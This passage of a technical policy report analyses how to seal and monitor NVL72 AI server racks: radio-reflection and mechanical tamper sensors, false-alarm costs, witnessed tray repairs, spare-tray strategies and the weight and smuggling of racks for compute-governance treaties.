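The reflectors also make the system harder to deceive. Someone who has studied an identical machine could in principle transmit a signal that cancels the effect of their break-in, but if the reflectors use secret settings, the attacker doesn't know what to cancel. In a simulation of this attack, the system missed fewer than 10% of the needles with a 320 MHz band. The attack is relevant to racks because a host with 139 of them has many to practise on, although no two have exactly the same cable runs.

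### Monitoring a whole room

Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023), in *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, applied the same principle to a steel container measuring 6 by 2.2 by 2.1 m, about 19 times the volume of the rack. They designed the system for nuclear warheads in storage and name data centres as another possible use. It has 20 aluminium mirrors on motors, each with 200 possible positions, and works as follows:

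1. The inspector installs the mirrors, picks many random combinations of positions and records the radio response to each. This list stays secret.
2. The host closes the room, and the inspector leaves.
3. From then on, the inspector regularly sends the host a combination from the list. The host has to set the mirrors and return the measured response within a short time.
4. The inspector compares the response with the recorded one and deletes the pair from the list.

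The host can't prepare the answers because there are too many combinations. A false answer would not match the list, so the inspector doesn't need to trust any electronics in the room. This is valuable for a treaty, because the two sides would otherwise have to agree on a sensor that neither could have manipulated.

Over four weeks, the responses stayed stable enough to tell one combination from another. The container held empty steel drums, and moving one of them by about 1 mm changed the average response by more than three standard deviations of the normal variation. Moving it 7.5 mm changed the response as much as removing the drum.

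The host could also try to train a neural network to predict the responses. The researchers' best network failed with a million examples. They estimated that it would succeed with 11 million, which would take about eight weeks of continuous measurement to collect. A rack that has to stay sealed for years would need more mirrors to extend this time.

The inspector's own list is manageable. Asking one question a minute for a year requires 525,600 recorded answers, which take about 58 hours to record at 0.4 seconds each.

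The main limitation is that nothing else in the container moved, whereas a running rack has fans, warm cables and changing temperatures. The method seems much more promising for racks that an agreement requires to stay switched off, such as the shut-down hardware that Koopmanschap and Barten describe. There, the inspector wants to know whether anyone has moved or removed anything, which is exactly what the experiment tested.

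### Fitting a radio sensor to an NVL72

| Experiment | Volume | What entered or moved | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium box | 0.02 m³ | 0.1 mm needle, 16 mm deep | Empty |
| Server | 0.03 m³ | 1 mm needle, 40 mm deep | Running for ten days |
| Desktop PC | 0.04 m³ | 0.3 mm needle, 20 mm deep | One fan on or off |
| Container | 28 m³ | Drum, by 1 mm | Undisturbed for four weeks |
| NVL72 | 1.4 m³ | No result in these experiments | Fans, coolant and 120 kW of heat |

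The rack is larger than the server and smaller than the container, but its contents make intrusions harder to detect than in either. It contains 27 compute and switch trays with metal casings, so a signal from an antenna near the door would barely reach the circuit boards.

Each tray is only 44 mm high, which would limit antennas placed inside it. Staat and colleagues report that the area within a quarter of a wavelength of a metal wall may be insensitive. That distance is 37 mm at 2 GHz and 8 mm at 9 GHz. Below about 3.4 GHz, the whole tray would fall within the insensitive area. Higher frequencies would shrink this area, and the researchers propose trying them, but they didn't test any above 9 GHz.

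The antennas would be more practical in the gap between the enclosure wall and the trays. There, they could detect an opened door, a missing panel or a tool being inserted, even if they couldn't detect a change inside a tray. The extension frame provides some of this space at no extra cost.

### Doors, vibration, seals and cameras

The simplest sensor is a switch on each door and removable panel that breaks or closes a circuit when the panel moves. According to documentation quoted by Staat and colleagues, Amazon's module for managing customers' cryptographic keys, certified at the second-highest level, has a removable cover and a switch that triggers the erasure of its secrets. A rack needs only a handful of switches, which cost very little and rarely misfire, but they don't detect someone who cuts through a panel and leaves the door shut.

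Vibration sensors cover the space between the switches. An accelerometer on a steel panel picks up drilling or sawing anywhere on that panel, so about six could cover the cabinet. They would also pick up the coolant pumps, any technician working on the next rack, and the tray fans, of which a GB300 rack has 144, turning up to 567 times a second. The detector therefore needs a baseline of normal vibration and has to respond to departures from it. It can't detect someone who works slowly and quietly enough, so it should supplement a mesh, not replace it.

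A numbered seal protects a joint and takes no measurement, so the number of seals depends on the number of doors and panels and hardly at all on the cabinet's size. Four per rack would make 556 at the example site. A seal only provides evidence if the inspector can see it. Entrust's *Physical Security*, the documentation for a small security module called the nShield Edge, describes an epoxy coating that would show signs of tampering but doesn't count as evidence because it lies behind another seal, where nobody can inspect it.

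When racks stand in a row, each side wall faces a neighbouring rack and is hard to inspect. The two side walls make up 55% of the cabinet's surface, while the front and back, which an inspector can easily examine, make up only 31%. If the host could reach a side wall by opening the neighbouring rack, even perfect seals on the front and back would not reveal the intrusion. The designer should therefore put a mesh or vibration sensors on the side walls first, or require inspectors to pull some racks out of the row.

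Cameras record who approaches the cabinet. Petrie and Aarne consider them easy to adapt from the monitoring of nuclear material, and most data centres already have them. They scale well because one camera can cover an aisle. But the host controls the building, and Tobisch and colleagues point out that it can be hard to prove that the footage is live and comes from the right place. A sensitive site may not allow an inspector's cameras.

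A camera is still useful alongside other sensors. If a rack's alarm goes off while the camera shows an empty aisle, a fault is more likely than a break-in. If a technician spends an hour behind a rack with no work order, the inspector knows which seals to check first, even without an alarm.

### What disturbs a running rack

The published radio tests used one PC fan and one air-cooled server. An NVL72 has many more sources of disturbance, and the designer needs to know how each affects the sensors:

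- **Fans.** They run all the time and change speed with the load. Their blades move through the radio field, and their airflow can shift loose cables.
- **Heat.** If the steel frame warms by 15 degrees between idle and full load, it grows about 0.4 mm taller. That is not far below the 1 mm movement that the container experiment detected.
- **Coolant.** Most of it flows inside metal, where radio waves can't reach it. Changes in pump speed can still shake the manifolds and move the hoses.
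- **Tray movement.** Pulling out a single tray changes the interior far more than any needle would. After an authorised repair, the system needs a new reference.
- **Radio noise.** The 5,184 cables of the NVLink spine carry signals over a range that includes the sensor's whole band. Staat and colleagues had no trouble with interference in a busy office, but their server had nothing like the spine.

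Taking a separate reference for each normal state could deal with some of this. In the server experiment, the response jumped when the power supply came on, when the server started, and when it was under load, but stayed fairly steady within each state. A rack's management system could send the sensor the expected state, but whoever controls that system could report a false state to hide a break-in. For a treaty, the sensor should therefore determine the state independently, for example from the current in the power feeds.

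A continuous trial on a loaded rack would settle many of these questions. It would have to run through software updates, pump failures and a hot summer, with thresholds that the testers set in advance. The people inserting the probes should not be the people who designed the sensor.

### What false alarms cost

If the sensors on each rack raise only one false alarm a year, the example site has 139 a year, or one every 2.6 days. If one real break-in happens that year, 139 of the 140 alarms are false, and guards may have stopped looking carefully by the time the real one comes. A host that wanted to open a rack would benefit from frequent alarms.

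If each sealed tray raised false alarms as often as a sealed rack, the site's 3,753 compute and switch trays would produce about ten a day. To match the total from sealed racks, each tray would have to average 27 years between false alarms.

The radio system takes about 2.5 seconds to produce each reading, which is an average of ten consecutive measurements. That makes 12.6 million readings a year, so one false alarm a year allows a false-alarm rate of only one in 12.6 million. The 2.4% rate from the desktop PC would mean over 800 false alarms a day. Averaging more readings would cancel out random noise, but not a slow drift in temperature.

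Ten quiet days on one server are also weak evidence of reliability. There is a simple rule for the highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, after a period with no false alarms:

highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ length of the quiet period

Ten days without a false alarm are consistent with a rate of up to 110 a year. Showing that the rate is below one per rack per year takes three rack-years of operation without a false alarm, which the example site could collect in about eight days. Showing that the whole site would have fewer than one a year takes 417 rack-years, or three years of running every rack.

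Requiring two sensors to agree can reduce false alarms, but an attacker then has to defeat only one of them. If each sensor misfires once a year and the alarm requires both within ten seconds, independent misfires would coincide about once in 11,000 years. False alarms would be much more frequent in practice, because the same leak or power cut would often set off both sensors. Petrie and Aarne prefer a distributed network in which any sensor can trigger the response, so that there is no single point to attack. With twenty such sensors, each could misfire at most once in 20 years to keep the rack to one false alarm a year.

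The best compromise is probably to let any one sensor alert a guard or trigger an investigation, but to require stronger evidence for any action that can't be undone. Unlike a change in the radio signal, a broken mesh line is strong evidence by itself because little else could cause it.

Staat and colleagues argue that any loss of power to the sensors must count as a break-in, because nobody can tell what happened while they were off. Each rack therefore needs a battery for its sensors, and a battery that dies early is another source of false alarms.

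### What the rack should do when the alarm goes off

| Response | Main use | Cost at one false alarm per rack per year |
|---|---|---|
| Record the event and call a guard | Treaty inspection | A visit every 2.6 days |
| Stop the rack's work until someone checks it | Treaty inspection, weight protection | 139 hours a year if each stop halts a site-wide training run for an hour |
| Erase keys and cut the power | Weight protection | 139 rack-days a year if each inspection takes a day |
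| Permanently disable the accelerators | Supplier control | About 6,300 accelerators in the first year |

A log is enough for treaty inspection, as long as the host can't edit it after breaking in. The safest way to ensure this is to have the sensors send a regular "all OK" signal, signed with a small key that they use for nothing else. If they detect a break-in, they erase the key, which stops the signal but leaves the accelerators working. A false alarm then requires one inspection and a new key.

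The response to an intrusion has to be quick to protect model weights. Petrie and Aarne put the response time of active sensors at close to a millisecond, while the radio system needs seconds. A mesh or a switch should therefore trigger the erasure, with the radio system as a second layer.

Erasing the keys protects stored copies of the model, but the working copy sits unencrypted in the accelerators' memory. An H100 could overwrite its 80 gigabytes of memory in about 27 milliseconds at its full 3 terabytes per second, but only if its software still works as intended, which is a poor assumption during an attack. The enclosure can instead shut off all eight power shelves, and the memory then loses its contents within seconds. The coolant can keep flowing, so the shutdown doesn't damage anything. Somebody has to inspect the inside of the rack before its keys are restored, because attestation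 can't detect an added probe.

If a false alarm permanently disabled the rack, a rate of one per rack per year would disable about 63% of the racks in the first year, or 88 racks at this site. To lose no more than one rack a year, the owner would need a rate of one false alarm in 139 years per rack. Demonstrating that rate takes 417 rack-years, and a buyer would be right to refuse a system without such evidence.

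The radio sensor also creates a risk of sabotage. If its response destroys hardware, an attacker could ruin 72 accelerators by causing interference near the cabinet. Staat and colleagues argue that jamming the sensor gains an attacker nothing, since it triggers the response, but this applies only to an attacker who wants the secrets. The shielding makes jamming from outside harder, but the designer should never let the radio sensor trigger a destructive response by itself.

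A rack enclosure around unmodified trays can record a break-in, erase its own keys and cut the power, but it can't permanently disable the accelerators. To do that, a supplier would also have to modify the trays. Nvidia would have to design the microscopic fuses of the flexHEG proposal into the chip. The capacitors that Petrie and Aarne suggest are easier to add to existing hardware, though each of the 72 accelerators would need its own circuit inside the tray.

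## Replacing failed trays without losing the seal

Parts of a large AI cluster fail every day, and almost every repair on an NVL72 requires opening the cabinet. A rack seal is practical only if staff rarely need to open the cabinet, or if they can reseal it in a way the other side trusts.

### What each repair involves

Lenovo's *Remove a compute tray* gives step-by-step instructions for the company's GB300 rack. A trained technician powers off the tray, unplugs its cables, opens a handle on each side of the front and slides the tray out until it stops. The technician then releases a latch on each rail and moves the tray onto a lift. Lenovo's lifting warnings cover loads of 18 to 32 kg, which normally require two people, and loads of 32 to 55 kg, which normally require three.

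The tray is still full of coolant. After capping the connectors, the technician blows the liquid out with compressed air, which takes about five minutes, and fills the tray with nitrogen at 25 psi. A tag records the date, pressure, coolant type and technician's name. The drives come out before the tray goes back to Lenovo in a bag with a tamper label.

Lenovo's *Install a compute tray to the rack* describes the reverse process. The technician can first test whether the new tray has held its nitrogen pressure, then pumps in coolant until no bubbles appear, checks the connectors for damage or dirt and slides the tray into the rack. The job needs a lift, an air compressor, a pump, a nitrogen cylinder, two coolant containers and a spill kit. Most of this equipment can stand away from the rack, because technicians drain and fill the trays outside it.

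Replacing a switch tray requires the same equipment and a trained technician, according to Lenovo's *Remove an NVLink switch tray* and *Install an NVLink switch tray to the rack*. Removing a switch tray affects the rack more than removing a compute tray, because it cuts the NVLink bandwidth of all 72 accelerators by a ninth instead of taking four accelerators offline.

Power supplies are much easier to replace. In its GB200 service manual, NVIDIA (2025) tells staff to look for an amber light, push a tab and pull the supply out of its shelf. The rack keeps running as long as at least four power shelves are healthy. Staff can also remove the small controller on each shelf while the power stays on. Lenovo's *Hardware replacement procedures* lists data drives as hot-swap parts, but NVIDIA has staff power down the compute tray before replacing one and rebuild the drive array afterwards.

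| Job | Who does it | What has to stop | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply | Operator's staff | Nothing, if four shelves are healthy | Front |
| Power shelf controller | Operator's staff | Nothing | Front |
| Data drive | Operator's staff | One compute tray | Front |
| Compute tray | Trained technician | One compute tray | Front |
| Switch tray | Trained technician | One switch tray | Front |
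| Cable cartridge, manifold or bus bar | Trained technician | Probably the whole rack | Back |

Every job in the table breaks a rack seal, even swapping a single power supply. Restarts, firmware updates and diagnostics don't, because staff can do them over the management network.

Most repairs require opening only the front door. If the front and back have separate seals, the back can stay shut much longer, which helps protect the spine, manifolds and bus bar. But an empty tray slot leads straight to the spine's connectors, so someone with a long tool could reach them from the front during a repair.

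### How often a rack would need opening

Suppose that 5% of accelerators fail each year and that each failure leads to one opening. A rack then expects 72 × 0.05 = 3.6 openings a year. If the failures are independent:

chance of no opening in a year = e^(−3.6) = 2.7%

The chance of two or fewer is 30%. The example site would have about 500 openings a year, or two every working day.

The 5% is only an illustration, and published rates differ widely because operators count different things. The best figure for recent racks comes from Reflection, an AI company that trained its Beam model on 6,144 GB300 accelerators. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the job recovered 103 times in a run of 21.9 days, 1.7 of which went to other uses of the cluster. That is about 30 recoveries per 100 accelerators per year. But a job can crash because of software, and a machine that drops out can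 come back without a repair. Late in the run, Reflection changed its alert thresholds, how often it saved its progress and how it detected hardware faults, and the productive share of the run rose from 73% to 92%. At least some of the lost time therefore had little to do with broken parts.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed breakdown for a recurring job at Meta with about 32,000 accelerators. The job was interrupted 2.3 times per 1,000 servers per day, and hardware caused 78% of the interruptions. Of the 678 interruptions in the paper's table, 214 came from the accelerators themselves, mostly from their memory. With eight accelerators per server, that is 3.3 accelerator-caused interruptions per 100 accelerators per year.

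Even that probably overstates the number of replacements. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, about five interruptions each. But they also expect a failure every 18 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, almost three times the failure rate per server in the smaller job.

Other sources fall in a similar range:

- Meta's earlier Llama 3 run, as Lockwood summarises it on a personal website, had 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 accelerators. Faulty accelerators caused 148 and their memory another 72.
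- IBM found hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% per month, many of which needed repair by the vendor, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). If this is a share of eight-accelerator servers, it means 3 to 7.5 failures per 100 accelerators per year.
- Hoffman and Smith (2026), in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, offer a rule of thumb from inside Nvidia, that above 10,000 accelerators a 0.01% failure rate is "a daily guarantee". They don't define a failure, but one a day would be 365 a year at a site the size of the example.

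The definition can also leave out faults that require opening the rack. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) counts only faults for which Nvidia's driver reports an error code, such as a lost accelerator or a broken NVLink connection. Such a count would omit a failed pump or power supply.

| Evidence | What counts as a failure | Per 100 accelerators per year | Openings per rack per year | Chance of none | Openings per year at the example site |
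|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | Accelerator needs replacing | 5 | 3.6 | 2.7% | 500 |
| Hoffman and Smith | Not defined | 3.7 | 2.6 | 7% | 365 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | Interruption due to an accelerator or its memory | 3.3 | 2.4 | 9% | 330 |
| IBM, in *ReviveMoE* | Hardware failure | 3 to 7.5 | 2.2 to 5.4 | 12% to 0.5% | 300 to 750 |
| Llama 3, in Lockwood | Interruption due to an accelerator or its memory | 9.3 | 6.7 | 0.1% | 930 |
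| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Any recovery of the job | 30 | 22 | Almost 0% | 3,000 |

The last row is an upper limit because it counts crashes of every kind. The other rows suggest between two and seven openings per rack per year, so 5% is a reasonable working figure. But all the figures come from older types of server, and the rate for an NVL72 could be higher or lower. Before relying on rack seals, the parties to an agreement should ask operators for their records of replaced trays, which would give a better estimate than any count of interruptions.

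If 5% of switch trays and 5% of power shelves also fail each year, they add 0.45 and 0.4 openings per rack, respectively. Salpekar and colleagues recorded 30 interruptions due to drives alongside the 214 due to accelerators, and the same proportion here would add 0.5. The total would then be about five openings per rack and 690 across the site each year, and fewer than 1% of racks would stay shut all year. Power supplies can usually wait for the next opening, though, because the rack can run on half of its shelves.

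The spine's reliability is harder to quantify. Patel and Nishball (2025) reported in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that the copper connections were still not very reliable after extensive testing, and that the tools for diagnosing them were poor. The situation has improved enough since then for Reflection to train a large model on such racks. Poor diagnosis is a particular problem in a sealed rack, because staff may replace a tray, close the rack and then discover that the fault was in the cable.

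Failures also cluster, so the number of openings varies more between racks than the formula suggests. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) describes one server that lost contact with an accelerator three times in ten months, and another that did so twice in about a month. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) notes that machines that had failed before were more likely to fail again, even after repair. If a fifth of the racks caused half of the openings, about 8% of racks would get through a year unopened instead of 2.7%, but the worst fifth would need nine openings each. Repeated repairs to the same rack are therefore normal, which makes suspicious racks harder for an inspector to spot.

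### Opening the rack less often

The easiest remedy is to leave failed parts in place and use spares inside the same seal. Petrie and Aarne compare this to solid-state drives, which contain extra memory to replace the parts that wear out. They argue that using spares is simpler in an NVL72 than in a grid such as Google's TPUs. Every accelerator in the NVL72 connects to the central switches, so the rest can still reach each other when one fails. In a grid, chips pass on traffic for their neighbours, so the network has to route around a failed chip.

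Operators already keep spare trays to avoid interruptions. Reflection runs its main jobs on 16 of the 18 trays in each rack and keeps the other two as warm spares, which do less important work until another tray fails. CoreWeave, a cloud provider, tells customers to plan for up to two unavailable trays per rack. If more than two are unavailable, it takes the whole rack out of use for repairs. Spares must be in the same rack because a job needs trays that share one NVLink network.

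With two spares, staff open the rack only after the third failure. At 3.6 failures a year, that happens about every ten months, and the site's 500 openings fall to about 167. Roughly a third of racks would stay sealed through a given year. To give each rack a 90% chance of that, the owner would need five spare trays, more than a quarter of the rack.

No reasonable number of spares would keep a rack sealed for its whole life. After three years, about eight of the 18 trays would contain at least one failed accelerator. Much less capacity would be lost if the software could keep using the working accelerators in those trays, since only about ten of the 72 would have failed by then. This would take some work because jobs tend to run on whole trays in round numbers, and it wouldn't help with faults that disable the entire tray.

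Two idle trays are also expensive. Patel and Nishball put the price of a GB200 rack at $3.1 million for a large buyer, so a ninth of it is about $340,000 per rack, or $48 million at the example site. Petrie and Aarne guess that owners would accept extra costs of 1 to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulation and 20% with strong political backing. By that guess, setting aside 11% of the trays is acceptable only with strong political backing. However, an operator who already keeps these spares for reliability loses little more by sealing the rack, at least until the spares start to fail.

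Spare compute trays don't help when a switch tray fails. At a 5% annual failure rate, the example site would lose about 63 switch trays a year. The owner could leave a failed one in place only if the software can run with eight switch trays instead of nine, and every accelerator in the rack would then lose a ninth of its NVLink bandwidth.

Another remedy is to put more of the parts that need service outside the seal, along with the pumps and filters. Moving the power shelves out would avoid less than one opening per rack every two years, and staff can postpone most of those, so it doesn't justify cutting two large holes in the enclosure for the bus bar. The owner could remove the drives and keep data on encrypted storage elsewhere, which would also leave fewer copies of the model in the rack. Accelerators and their memory cause most of the openings, but they have to stay inside because the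 seal is there to protect them.

Operators could instead seal each tray and replace a failed one as a unit. This would take more seals, but technicians could open the cabinet at any time and remove the failed tray with its seal unbroken. They would need to reach the coolant and NVLink connectors at the back of the tray. Lenovo also wants the drives removed before a tray is returned for repair, so the drives would need a separate compartment outside the tray's seal. The repair workshop would still have to break the seal to fix anything.

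The remaining option is to open the rack with inspectors present and seal it again. If each repair takes half a day, 500 repairs a year at a site of only 10,008 accelerators would occupy one team full-time. With two spare trays per rack, the same team could cover three such sites. Combining spares with witnessed repairs therefore seems the most practical arrangement for a treaty. It doesn't suit supplier control, where no inspector is present and the supplier would have to send its own technicians or leave broken racks unrepaired.

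### A witnessed repair, step by step

In the treaty case, the host's technician should do all the work while inspectors watch. The host would not want foreign inspectors to touch its hardware, and the inspectors gain nothing by handling it. A repair could go as follows.

1. **The host files a fault ticket.** It names the rack and tray and includes the error log. A host that wants an excuse to open the rack could invent the fault, because it controls the software that writes the log. The inspectors can ask to watch a diagnostic test, such as NVIDIA's 20-minute stress test, and have a laboratory confirm the defect later. Counting tickets helps less. At 3.6 openings a year, about four of the 139 racks would reach eight or more by chance.

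2. **The inspectors check the closed rack.** They compare the seal numbers with the file, photograph every joint and read the sensor log before anybody touches the door. If the host has already broken in, the repair is its best opportunity to destroy the evidence. A wrong number or a gap in the log at this stage means an investigation, not a repair.

3. **The host moves its work off the rack.** Lenovo has technicians power off only the failed tray, but the others may still hold secrets, and their NVLink traffic passes unencrypted through the spine. Shutting down the whole rack is safer for the host. A restart cost Reflection about an hour, so 500 extra restarts of a site-wide job would take up almost 6% of the year. Salpekar and colleagues avoid most of this loss by restarting only the part of the job that used the failed server. The host might be tempted to keep the rack running, and the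 power feeds would show that.

4. **The technician opens the front door and removes one tray.** Both manufacturers warn against pulling out several trays at once, because the rack could tip over. This also leaves the inspectors only one slot to watch. The technician could use the moment to push a small device into the slot or clip it to a connector. Inspectors should therefore count the tools before and after, and examine the slot with a camera on a flexible cable before the new tray goes in. The lift may block their view, so a second person needs to stand on its other side.

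5. **The inspectors take custody of the old tray.** They record its serial numbers and seal it into a case once the technician has drained it and taken out the drives, which stay with the host. Custody matters because each failed accelerator usually comes out with three working ones. Over a year, 500 repairs would release up to 1,500 working accelerators, as many as 20 full racks contain. The host could collect these for a secret cluster. Inspectors would notice if a case went missing or a serial number didn't turn up at the workshop, provided that somebody compares the lists.

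6. **The inspectors choose the replacement.** They pick a tray at random from a stock that they examined earlier and have kept under seal. If the host picked it, the host could supply a modified one. Lenovo's nitrogen tag offers a small additional check, since a tray that has lost much more pressure than usual may have had its coolant loop opened. It is weak evidence, because the pressure falls slowly anyway and anyone with a nitrogen cylinder can restore it.

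7. **The new accelerators prove their identity.** Each signs a random number chosen by the inspectors with its private key, and they check the signature against a list of the keys of genuine devices. According to Petrie and Aarne, the manufacturer would normally supply that list, and Nvidia already supports checks without an internet connection. They suggest that every party that monitors the manufacturing should publish its own list, so that a false entry in one would stand out. If someone has copied a key into a fake device, the same identity may appear in two places. A genuine chip with a probe beside it passes this test, so the inspectors also have to look at the boards. On GB200 racks, which can't use Nvidia's confidential computing, the signed statement may have to come from a guarantee processor.

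8. **The technician fits the tray and tests it.** Lenovo warns against using a tray with damaged or dirty connectors. The stress test should run while the front door is still open, because a replacement that fails after sealing means another witnessed opening. The host could also sabotage a connector to make sure of a later repair. The photographs from the fourth step help the inspectors recognise new damage.

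9. **The inspectors seal the rack and record a new baseline.** They fit new numbered seals, enter the numbers in the file and take new reference readings from the sensors once the rack is warm and under load. This is the riskiest step. Anything the host hid inside during the repair becomes part of the new reference, and the sensors will treat it as normal from then on. A large difference from the old reference deserves an explanation, but swapping a tray changes the readings by itself.

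10. **The host and the inspectors update the keys.** The rack gets new keys, and the other racks stop accepting the old tray. If the removed accelerators later turn up in a cluster that requires approval, their request will fail. A cluster that never asks for approval won't reveal them, which is why the inspectors also need the custody records.

Witnessing only some of the repairs would be cheaper, but the host would know which ones were unwatched and could cheat during those. If the inspectorate can't attend every repair, it should later reopen some repaired racks without warning. The odds of picking a tampered rack are the same as for random seal checks, but the inspectors would also have to recognise what the host had hidden inside.

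An owner who wants to protect model weights can use a shorter version of the procedure with its own guards as witnesses. The main difference is that the owner must erase the rack's keys before the door opens, as it would after an alarm. It should also destroy the old drives instead of storing them. One dishonest technician is the most likely attacker here, so two people should watch every repair, and neither should be able to approve a repair ticket alone.

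## What the rack's weight does and does not prevent

A host that can't open a sealed rack unnoticed might try to take the whole cabinet. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, once claimed that such racks were too big to smuggle, according to *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times from November 2026. The report traces one to a data centre in Shanghai, where US rules forbid shipping it without a licence. Weight slows anyone moving an intact rack, but it barely hinders someone who pulls out the trays and does nothing to stop someone who modifies the hardware in place.

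### Moving the whole rack

*This is what Nvidia's Exaflop supercomputer-in-a-rack looks like* (Williams, 2024) gives the GB200 rack's mass as 1.36 tonnes. The GB300 version can weigh more than 1.5 tonnes, and a steel enclosure 3 mm thick would add about 220 kg. Nobody can lift that by hand, but an ordinary pallet truck carries two tonnes or more, so a rack can be taken out through the loading dock it came in by. The 139 racks at the example site weigh 189 tonnes in total, and about nine lorries carrying up to 24 tonnes each could remove them all.

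The floor is a bigger obstacle at the destination. Introl's *Why the NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 (Blackwell Ultra) Matters*, a vendor's guide, divides the rack's weight by its footprint of 0.64 square metres and gets about 21 kilonewtons per square metre. Introl notes that Nvidia publishes no official figure. Designers usually allow about 3 kilonewtons per square metre for an office. A rolling rack also concentrates its weight on a few wheels. Lenovo warns in its setup guide for another heavy rack that some floors may need plates to spread the load along the route from the loading dock.

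Once the rack has arrived, the receiving site needs:

- About 120 kW of power for a GB200 rack or 135 kW for GB300. IntuitionLabs' *NVIDIA HGX Platform* (2025) gives 10 to 12 kW per rack as the limit at most traditional colocation sites, which rent out space for other companies' servers.
- A 480-volt three-phase supply, coolant at 30 to 45°C and a distribution unit that can remove 150 to 200 kW, according to iFactory's *Complete NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Power Plant Deployment Guide*, another vendor's page.
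- Spare parts from somewhere other than Nvidia. The company told Associated Press, in *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), that it gives no service or support to diverted systems. At the working rate of 3.6 accelerator failures a year, a smuggled rack would start to lose trays within months.

A warehouse or an ordinary server room could not meet these requirements, but a company building a data centre for AI could. The planners of the Shanghai site want it to hold up to 800,000 servers. A single 120 kW rack is also far too small for a satellite to find.

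The cost of moving a rack is unlikely to stop anyone. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia B300 servers sell for $1 million in China* (2026), a server with eight accelerators sells for about $1 million in China and about $550,000 in the US. The same percentage mark-up on a $3.1 million rack would be worth about $2.5 million, many times the cost of the lorry, pallet truck and floor plates. The weight helps mostly by making the move conspicuous, which only matters if somebody is watching the loading dock.

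### Pulling out the trays

The rack is hard to move whole but easier to move in pieces. Its 27 compute and switch trays would average 50 kg if they accounted for all 1,360 kg. The frame, power shelves and manifolds make up part of that total, so the average tray is lighter, and two or three people could lift it. The NVLink spine weighs only about 32 kg, though Huang struggled to hold one up on stage, according to PC Gamer's *Imagine how big Nvidia's GB200 AI superchip is in person*.

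Anyone who removes a compute tray takes four accelerators with it. Patel and Nishball's price of $3.1 million per rack comes to about $170,000 per compute tray, or $43,000 per accelerator. The tray and accelerator figures are a little high because the rack price also includes the switches and power equipment. Reported sales support the rack price. PC Gamer, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation that claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia chips reached a Chinese company, puts 32 GB200 racks at about $100 million, or $3.1 million each.

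A stolen tray is worth that much only if it works outside the rack. The tray is a complete computer with its own CPUs, network cards and drives, and outside the rack it lacks only power, coolant and NVLink. Power and coolant are fairly easy to improvise. A tray's share of the rack's load is under 7 kW, so a single 33 kW power shelf could run four trays. Each tray would need about 8 litres of water per minute if the water warms by 10 degrees. One tray would stay within the power limit of an ordinary colocation rack, though someone would have to add a pump and a radiator.

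NVLink is harder to replace. Without the switch trays, the four accelerators would have to exchange data through the CPUs or the network cards, and the cards are 18 times slower than NVLink. The compute tray has up to 744 GB of fast accelerator memory, so it could hold a model with several hundred billion parameters at one byte each. It would run the model slowly because the accelerators must exchange data at every step. A trillion-parameter model would need two trays.

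It is unclear whether Nvidia's software would start accelerators that can't detect any switches. Lenovo's service instructions cover moving trays in and out of a rack but not running a tray alone. Workshops that repair returned trays can presumably power them up, but a thief may not have the same tools. The safest assumption for a designer is that a lone tray works for small jobs. A thief who also takes the switch trays and the spine can rebuild the whole system in another frame. Trays are also valuable to somebody who already has a smuggled rack and can't get spare parts from Nvidia.

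### What smugglers have moved

Smugglers have had plenty of practice. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents, meaning the computing power of that many H100s, reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of the smuggling has come to light. Most of the large cases involve separate servers:

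- In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to Supermicro over $2.5 billion of servers that a company in Southeast Asia ordered in 2024 and 2025. They allege that at least $510 million worth went to China. The servers contained H100, H200 and B200 accelerators, according to TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War*. One defendant has since pleaded guilty and another not guilty.
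- In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors alleged that 74 of 130 B300 servers had entered China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) covers this case and the later stages of the Supermicro one.
- In May 2025, a shipment worth $11 million flew from Malaysia to Shanghai as "storage chassis". At $264,108 a unit, that is about 42 units. The Straits Times notes that the price and the customs code both fit AI servers.
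- In November 2025, prosecutors charged four people with sending at least 50 H200s, several batches of H100s and ten HP supercomputers to China, as Maruccia (2025) reports in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*.

The rack in Shanghai is the best evidence that an NVL72 can reach China. A Chinese company pledged it for a loan of 96 million yuan, and Bloomberg found the serial number in the lender's filings. A public warranty database listed the number as a GB300 NVL72 made by Taiwan's Gigabyte. Gigabyte traced the rack to a Malaysian customer who received it in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) adds that it was a legally exported sample unit, and that Gigabyte had signed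 agreements against resale to restricted destinations.

Gigabyte says it doesn't know how the rack got to Shanghai, and no public evidence shows whether it travelled whole or in pieces. The case also rests on a number in a borrower's paperwork, which is weaker evidence than a sighting because a dishonest borrower could pledge a rack it doesn't have. Even so, Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

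Other NVL72 stories are weaker evidence of smuggling. In July 2025, the Financial Times found sellers in China offering GB200 systems but could not verify that they had any, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB200 AI servers are reportedly being smuggled into China*. According to 3DTested's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, the 32 racks that cost $100 million went to an Indonesian telecoms company, and a Shanghai start-up rented computing time on them. The racks didn't need to leave Indonesia, so their weight didn't prevent the rental, and a seal wouldn't have either.

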